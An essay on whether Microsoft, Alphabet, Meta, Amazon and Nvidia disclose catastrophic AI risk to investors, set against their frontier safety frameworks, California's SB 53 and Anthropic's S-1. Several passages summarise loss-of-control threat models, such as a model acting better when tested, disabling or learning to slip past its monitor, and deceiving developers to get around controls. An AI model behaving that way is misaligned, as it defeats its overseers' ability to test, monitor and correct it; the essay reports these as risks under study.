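Amazon promises not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold until it has found adequate safeguards, but it doesn't promise to stop developing one. Meta also requires safeguards before release. If a model reaches Meta's critical level, where continued development could itself contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will keep developing it only if the risks are "within acceptable levels". It promises to protect the weights of such a model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which gives it some room to decide that protection costs too much.

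Google DeepMind will release a model that has reached a threshold only after an internal governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, that body may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add little danger. This is reasonable for one company acting alone, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

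Outside reviewers have noted how much the frameworks leave to the companies' own judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that recent frameworks, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the frameworks' text supports much of its criticism. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April 2026 version an improvement but its governance section "thin".

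These promises could be expensive to keep, because a company might spend billions of dollars on a model and then have to delay, restrict or abandon it. Item 105 covers this kind of commercial risk, and a company could describe it without predicting any deaths. But when Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon explain in their filings why their AI spending might not earn a return, they cite weak demand, competition and shortages, and don't mention that their own safety policies might keep a model off the market.

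### California's frontier AI law

California has since made part of this voluntary practice a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Alphabet names the act in its February 2026 filing, but only as a source of safety and reporting obligations.

In *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), legislators defined catastrophic risk in two parts. The first is the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, from a single incident. The second is what the AI model does to contribute to it. The definition covers a model that does any of the following:

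- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere in much the same form.

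"Material" is used differently in the California act than in a 10-K. In securities law, it depends on what would matter to an investor. The California act concerns harm to people and property, and it expressly excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property damage. An AI accident that wiped $100 billion off a company's market value without injuring anyone or damaging any property would matter to shareholders, but it wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the act. An accident that killed 60 people would be large enough to meet the definition even if the share price didn't move.

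The act's main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All five companies easily pass the revenue test, so each one's coverage depends on the models it trains. A company that only sold chips to other developers wouldn't meet the computing test.

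| Duty | What a large frontier developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Framework | Publish and follow a policy that covers thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of weights and risks from internal use |
| Changes | Review the policy every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| New models | Publish a report with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results |
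| Internal use | Send the state summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |

A serious incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. Investors probably won't learn of such an incident from state records, because the act exempts the incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without naming companies.

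The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban's wording seems to cover statements in a 10-K too, because it isn't limited to safety frameworks.

Only California's attorney general can sue under the act, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Microsoft takes in that much revenue in about a minute and a half. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier one that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The fines alone would therefore give a large company little reason to warn shareholders about the act. But a public lawsuit over catastrophic risk could cost the company far more by damaging its reputation.

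All five companies had published a frontier safety policy before the act took effect, according to METR's list. Publishing a policy doesn't establish that the act applies to a company or that the policy meets the act's requirements. Microsoft is the most explicit about the connection between its policy and the law. It says it will run its first round of tests on any model covered by frontier rules in California, New York or the European Union, and it cites all three sets of rules as background to its February 2026 changes, which included adding loss of control.

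### The White House accord

In September 2026, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence", along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have invested in companies that did.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight for their frontier AI. Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, but Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the White House was considering making it binding. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the public needed to be confident the technology works as intended.

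Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia filed their latest 10-Ks months before the accord, so its absence from those filings is not significant. The accord may matter more for their next 10-Ks, because a majority of a company's directors must sign the filing, and the directors who sign in early 2027 will belong to boards that have promised to oversee the controls on frontier AI.

### Loss of control in the frameworks and in the filings

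The frameworks and filings differ most clearly on loss of control. Three of the companies describe it in their frameworks, but none of them does in its filings.

| Company | In its framework | Closest passage in its filings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | A model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". | People may need to review what AI takes in and produces, or provide "other forms of human oversight", including for agents (July 2026). |
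| Alphabet | "We cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". | Alphabet may not "identify or resolve all AI-related issues, deficiencies, and failures before they arise" (February 2026). |
| Meta | People lose "the ability to direct, modify, contain, or shut down AI systems" and can't feasibly regain it. | "AI may not develop in accordance with our expectations" (April 2026). |
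| Amazon | No such category | No such passage |

Microsoft's two statements are the fairest pair to compare, because it published the framework five months before the filing. Both are about people supervising AI that acts by itself. Microsoft tells investors in the filing that customers may need to provide human oversight. In the framework, it considers that a model might defeat such oversight through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". The filing does not mention that Microsoft is studying what happens if oversight fails.

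However, Microsoft has done less about loss of control than its definition of the risk might suggest. It has detailed thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but for loss of control it says only that it is researching how to test models and how much risk to accept. It hasn't set a threshold for loss of control, so it couldn't yet tell investors how close its models are to one.

Google DeepMind goes further, addressing the risk that a model could understand its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough to significantly undermine human control. Once a model has these abilities, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. By contrast, Alphabet's filing arguably no longer covers internal use, because its wording changed in February 2026 from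 AI "efforts" to "products and services".

Timing doesn't explain the difference, even though the current version of Google DeepMind's framework is newer than Alphabet's filing. The newsletter review says the April 2026 version merges misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) with AI research, so the framework already covered misalignment before then. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the previous version to 22 September 2025, more than four months before Alphabet filed its 10-K.

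Meta gives the most concrete account of how people might lose control of AI. It focuses on how testing before release and monitoring afterwards, which developers rely on, could fail. A model could behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested, and it could disable its monitor or learn what the monitor won't detect. Meta also promises to publish a description of how its models should behave, which will say that they should accept being shut down and shouldn't seek power by coercion.

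Meta begins this framework with its plan to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", then explains which catastrophes it wants to prevent while doing so. In its AI risk factor from the same month, it mentions superintelligence but lists only the familiar problems.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all treat AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons as a reason to hold back a model, but none of the four mentions such weapons when it warns investors about its AI. The closest warnings are general, such as Microsoft's about "malicious actors" and Meta's about activities that threaten people's safety.

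The filings match the frameworks much more closely on cyberattacks. Under Microsoft's framework, a model is high risk if it would meaningfully help someone with modest skills launch highly destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown software flaws. Microsoft's July 2026 filing warns investors of much the same attacks, but it doesn't warn that the attackers might be using a model Microsoft supplied.

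In its AI risk factor, Meta warns that people might use its technology for spear phishing. In its framework, Meta lists spear phishing "at massive scale" among the abilities that could contribute to a cyberattack with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The filing does not mention a catastrophe of this kind.

Companies probably find cyberattacks easier to discuss because they happen constantly and investors already expect to read about them. Microsoft itself has suffered serious attacks. No company has a comparable history with AI-assisted biological weapons or with losing control of a frontier model.

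### Why a framework isn't a forecast

In its safety framework, a company considers what a model could do without safeguards, and testing for a danger doesn't mean the company predicts it. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the harm a model might cause without such measures, and Meta notes that the catastrophes it lists "need not reflect current capabilities of our models".

In a 10-K, a company describes the risks to its business that remain despite its precautions. Managers could sincerely believe both that the threat of biological weapons justifies careful testing and that their safeguards make an attack using their model very unlikely. They could also doubt that such an attack, however terrible, would cost the company much.

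Microsoft and Alphabet both state in their filings that their website contents aren't part of the filing. An investor therefore can't assume that a danger described in the framework is also disclosed in the 10-K, and has to find the framework separately. The same is true of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), in which the company says it updated its approach to frontier risks and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, the same year its July 2026 filing covers.

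Regulation affects the frameworks, as it does the risk factors. Microsoft added loss of control to its framework after new rules in California, New York and the European Union. The addition is weak evidence that its managers had become more worried, because they may have been following the law.

But these differences don't explain everything. Microsoft says its framework tracks dangerous abilities that it believes "could emerge over the short-to-medium term", and leaves more speculative ones to research. The framework includes loss of control, so Microsoft places that danger in the nearer-term group. Meta will include a catastrophe only if it can identify a plausible way for it to happen. In a footnote on loss of control, Meta also says it assumes "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended.

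Preparing for a danger doesn't normally keep it out of a 10-K. Microsoft and Meta both warn investors about earthquakes, terrorism and pandemics, even though large companies have plans for all of these. They list such events because plans can fail, and the safeguards on a frontier model can fail too.

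## Judging the silence on catastrophic harm

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon probably should tell investors that their AI models could contribute to a catastrophe, especially by helping someone carry out an attack. The case is weaker for Nvidia. It is also, surprisingly, weaker for warning about human extinction than about smaller disasters. Companies can write a warning about catastrophic harm. The AI developer Anthropic published one in October 2026 and raised $81.3 billion from investors a few weeks later.

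### What a keyword search finds

Seven search terms should catch most explicit warnings of catastrophe: "catastroph", "existential", "extinction", "loss of control", "misalign", "biological" and "weapon". Microsoft uses two of them in the business description, risk factors and cybersecurity section of its July 2026 filing.

| Search term | Hits | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "catastroph" | 3 | All in one risk factor, about earthquakes, weather, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics that disrupt Microsoft's business |
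| "misalign" | 1 | "Misalignment of capacity investments", meaning data centres that don't match demand |
| The other five | 0 | |

Microsoft's "misalignment" is therefore about building too many data centres, or the wrong ones, and not about an AI system's goals.

A keyword search can miss a warning that uses different words, so passages that come close to a warning matter too. Microsoft mentions power grids as infrastructure that a catastrophic event might destroy, and it discusses AI-assisted cyberattacks in a separate passage. It doesn't connect the two to warn that such an attack could black out a region, and the harm it describes is to its own operations.

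The AI passages in the other four companies' filings contain no warning of catastrophe either. Alphabet comes closest to the subject when it names California's frontier AI law.

### The argument for disclosure

The argument that a company should disclose the risk has four premises:

1. The company thinks AI could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Its own models could contribute to that harm.
3. The cost to the company could be very large.
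4. A reasonable investor would want to know.

If all four premises are true, the risk is material and Item 105 calls for a warning. The frontier safety frameworks are good evidence for the first premise, because a company that thought an AI-assisted biological attack was impossible would have no reason to promise to withhold a model because of that risk.

### A small or unknowable chance

A company could accept that a catastrophe is possible but say that the chance is tiny or unknown. Informed people disagree enormously about the chance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears altogether. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate,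 so a lawyer might reasonably think that a warning would be of no use to investors.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports couldn't be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance, since doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and investors know it.

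AI companies have less evidence of harm than Matrixx did, because its reports came from people who said the product had already hurt them. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a test showing that a new model can guide an amateur through making a weapon. The company would find it much harder to leave that result out of its disclosures to investors than a general worry about where AI is heading.

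Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave out the hazard, although it does justify not giving investors a figure. Item 105 has no minimum probability, and companies routinely list events whose timing nobody can predict. Microsoft, for example, tells investors that its headquarters is in an earthquake zone without estimating when a major earthquake will happen.

### A risk that every company shares

An AI-assisted pandemic would hurt supermarkets and airlines as well as AI developers. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that apply to all companies, so Microsoft could argue that no particular company should have to list this one.

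A pandemic started by attackers with a model's help would be a generic risk for a supermarket, but the model's developer would also face lawsuits, investigations and perhaps a ban on its products. Even if the risk were generic, the rule would still allow companies to disclose it under the caption for general risks, as Microsoft does with its warning about earthquakes and pandemics.

The second premise fits Nvidia less well than the other four companies, because Nvidia mainly supplies chips. But it could still lose an enormous amount if governments reacted by limiting how many chips anyone may buy.

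Amazon has a further problem because it is one of the largest investors in Anthropic, which has warned its own shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By the time Amazon's next annual report is due in early 2027, its lawyers will need a reason for treating a danger that Anthropic considers worth disclosing as irrelevant to Amazon.

### Harm that falls on other people

The third premise, that the cost to the company could be very large, is the hardest to establish because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares, even if a catastrophe kills many people.

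Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That is a criticism of the disclosure rules as much as of Anthropic. If the public needs a separate document, a company may have a sound legal reason to leave harm to the public out of the one for investors.

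The company could still have to pay much of the cost. Microsoft warns that the clauses limiting its liability in customer contracts "may not withstand legal challenge". People hurt in an attack wouldn't have signed those contracts anyway, and they would have good reason to sue a company that could afford to pay. Insurance might not help much. Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

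Governments can also impose heavy costs on a company without anyone winning a lawsuit, as happened when Nvidia needed a licence to export one chip to China. They would probably act much more severely against a company whose model had helped kill thousands of people.

Human extinction would make shares in Microsoft and shares in a supermarket chain equally worthless, so an investor couldn't avoid the loss by selling one and buying the other. Some people would refuse to buy Microsoft's shares on moral grounds, but Atkins, the SEC's chairman, counts only financial returns when he decides what is material. On his view, the legal case for a warning is therefore strongest for disasters that most people and the stock market would survive, which include nearly everything that meets California's definition of catastrophic risk.

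### Weighing the chance against the size

The Supreme Court explained how to judge whether an uncertain event is material in Basic v. Levinson (1988). In 1977 and 1978, the company Basic denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was, and then it agreed to one at a higher share price. Shareholders who had sold too early sued. The Court held that materiality depends on the probability of the event, weighed against its magnitude for the company as a whole. It rejected Basic's argument that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. A merger can be so important to a small company that even early talks are material.

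A simple way to do the weighing is to multiply the two:

expected loss = probability of the event × loss to the company if it happens

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI company is worth $2 trillion and earns $100 billion a year. Suppose also that a catastrophe occurs within the next ten years and investigators trace it to the company's model. In the first case, the company bears little of the cost and loses 2% of its value, or $40 billion. In the second, governments restrict its products and it loses 40%, or $800 billion.

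| Chance within ten years | Expected loss if the company loses 2% | Expected loss if the company loses 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | $80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 100 | $400 million | $8 billion |

A company would be right to leave out a $4 million problem, the smallest figure, which is about 20 minutes' profit. It would find it hard to defend leaving out an $8 billion problem, the largest, which is about a month's profit. Nobody can observe either of the test's inputs, so two honest lawyers could apply it to the same company and reach opposite answers.

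Courts don't literally do this calculation, and it probably understates how much investors care about these risks. The expected loss in the bottom right-hand corner is only 0.4% of the company's value, but many people would want to know about a 1 in 100 chance of losing 40% of their money. Item 105 also requires companies to explain what makes an investment risky, which depends more on bad outcomes than on averages.

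Basic is less helpful to a shareholder who wants to sue over silence, because the company in that case had made false denials, and the Court noted that silence isn't misleading without a duty to speak. Item 105 creates such a duty, but after the Macquarie ruling the SEC is the most likely enforcer if one of the five companies has broken it by leaving out catastrophic harm.

### Wording that may already cover it

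Even if investors would want to know about catastrophic harm, a company can say it has already told them. Microsoft's general warnings about misuse and harm to society, read literally, cover a biological attack that kills a million people.

Warnings this broad are a good defence in court, but they can't help an investor judge how large the danger is. Microsoft doesn't explain how its models could contribute to mass harm or what would happen to its business afterwards.

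A company could also say that everybody knows about the danger. The safety frameworks are public, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that existential fears about AI "broke containment" in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the leading laboratories. Courts sometimes accept a defence like this in fraud cases, because investors can't be misled about something the market already knows. But all five companies write at length about recessions and competition, which everybody also knows about, and outsiders don't know how exposed each company thinks it is to the danger from AI.

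### Anthropic's warning

Semafor's columnists wondered how lawyers would write "we might cause the end of civilization" as a risk factor. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, appeared soon afterwards, on 26 October.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks, especially if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or give it a lot of autonomy. It said some people inside the company share this concern. Nolan quotes several passages on subjects the five listed companies avoid.

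| Subject | Anthropic, October 2026 | Closest wording from the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". | Microsoft: agents may need "other forms of human oversight". |
| Biological harm | Misuse, "including in the domain of biology", could do more harm than the AI-assisted cyberattacks seen so far. | Meta: people may use its AI for "activities that threaten people's safety". |
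| AI that does AI research | Misaligned models could undermine Anthropic's research and end up "operating outside of our intended controls". | Microsoft: AI-written code "could include errors, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities". |
| Testing | Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. | Alphabet: it may not identify all AI-related issues before they arise. |

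Under the four questions used to sort risk statements, Anthropic's warning lists misuse, loss of control and catastrophe as causes, and humanity as the victim. Part of the warning describes things that have already happened. Anthropic says attackers have used AI in major cyberattacks, and that its own models have improved at getting around some safety techniques.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks even this is too mild. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and tries to sound like a normal company. Investors may also miss the warning among about 94 pages of risk factors. That section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's stock market debut, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

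Despite the warning in its prospectus, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, 19 November, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This weakens any claim that a frank warning would scare off investors. It doesn't necessarily mean that investors don't care about the risk, because a fact can be material without changing anybody's decision. Buyers may have already known about the danger and thought the price made up for it.

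Anthropic had reasons to write the warning that don't apply to the five companies. It sells little besides AI, and it has talked about these dangers for years, so leaving them out would have looked like concealment. The law is also stricter for a company selling new shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if an S-1 leaves out a material fact that the rules required, and they generally don't have to prove intent to deceive. Anthropic's example shows that a company can publish such a warning, but it doesn't show that Microsoft or Amazon is obliged to publish one.

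### SpaceX and OpenAI

Strict liability can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX faced the same law and wrote something quite different. SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. The passages on AI content, regulation and data security in its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, contain no warning of a catastrophe or of people losing control of an AI system, although Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said for years that AI could endanger humanity.

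SpaceX is candid about smaller harms. It warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes may produce explicit, deceptive or abusive material. It discloses that authorities are investigating allegations that people used its AI to create nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised images of children, and that regulators have already cut off its access to some markets. Its list of AI risks includes two unusual entries, "sycophancy" and "AI deception", but SpaceX doesn't say whether the model or its user does the deceiving.

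SpaceX's prospectus uses the phrase "loss of control" for spacecraft that re-enter the atmosphere over populated land and might break up or scatter debris. SpaceX also warns that a cyberattack on its satellites could set off a chain of collisions and make whole orbits unusable. These are rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people, and SpaceX describes them clearly. The difference from AI may be that rockets have blown up before and regulators license every launch.

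Much of SpaceX's wording about AI resembles that in other companies' filings. It lists misinformation, deepfakes, bias, discrimination and toxicity in the same order as Meta. Its sentence about public confidence in AI closely follows Nvidia's, and it shares Alphabet's phrase "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Lawyers evidently reuse what other companies have published, so omissions can spread between filings as easily as warnings. Anthropic has now supplied some wording on catastrophic risk that other companies could also reuse.

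OpenAI may be the next test. In June, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had confidentially submitted an S-1 and hadn't decided when to list. The public can't read that filing yet, but if OpenAI goes ahead, it will have to publish its risk factors before it sells any shares. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia will then each have a financial interest in a second developer that discusses these dangers.

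### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, usually asking the board for a report. In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that generative AI spreads misinformation. Another proposal asked Amazon to set up a board committee on AI. The boards opposed the proposals, arguing that their existing oversight and reports were enough, and none passed.

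The defeat of a shareholder proposal is weaker evidence of investors' views at Alphabet and Meta than elsewhere, because the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg can defeat any proposal at Meta by himself. The proposals were about misinformation and oversight, not weapons or loss of control, and this is better evidence of what investors care about. If shareholders who care enough about AI to draft a proposal don't ask about catastrophic harm, a company's lawyers can more easily argue that a reasonable investor isn't interested in it.

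Large investors' complaints about SpaceX support the same conclusion. SOC Investment Group wrote to the SEC in June 2026 that the company's prospectus left out key details about xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The group singled out the departure of xAI's co-founders.

Companies can also block shareholder proposals more easily now. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that it would stop giving its view on most plans to leave a proposal off the ballot for the coming season of annual meetings. A company no longer has to persuade the staff before excluding a proposal, although the shareholder can still go to court.

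### What the SEC has asked for

Under Gary Gensler, the SEC warned against exaggerated AI claims, or "AI washing", and in March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. That year its staff also set out what they expected in annual reports. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues summarise it, companies should define what they mean by AI, describe risks specific to their own business and have evidence for their claims.

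A request for company-specific risks could in principle cover the risk that a developer's models might help somebody make a weapon. But the SEC fined companies for making AI sound too good, and it didn't mention catastrophic harm in those cases. A developer that was vague about the dangers of its models therefore had little reason to fear a similar fine.

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, answered that existing rules already require companies to disclose what is material, and that the SEC should resist writing new requirements for every new technology. On that view, each company's lawyers still decide whether to mention catastrophic harm, and so far they have left it out.

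Disclosure of climate and cybersecurity risks went through a similar stage. Earlier research reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies often under-reported climate risks until regulators stepped in. Companies also wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, though researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. SEC guidance on catastrophic AI risk would probably lead all five companies to address it within a year, but they might all add the same paragraph.
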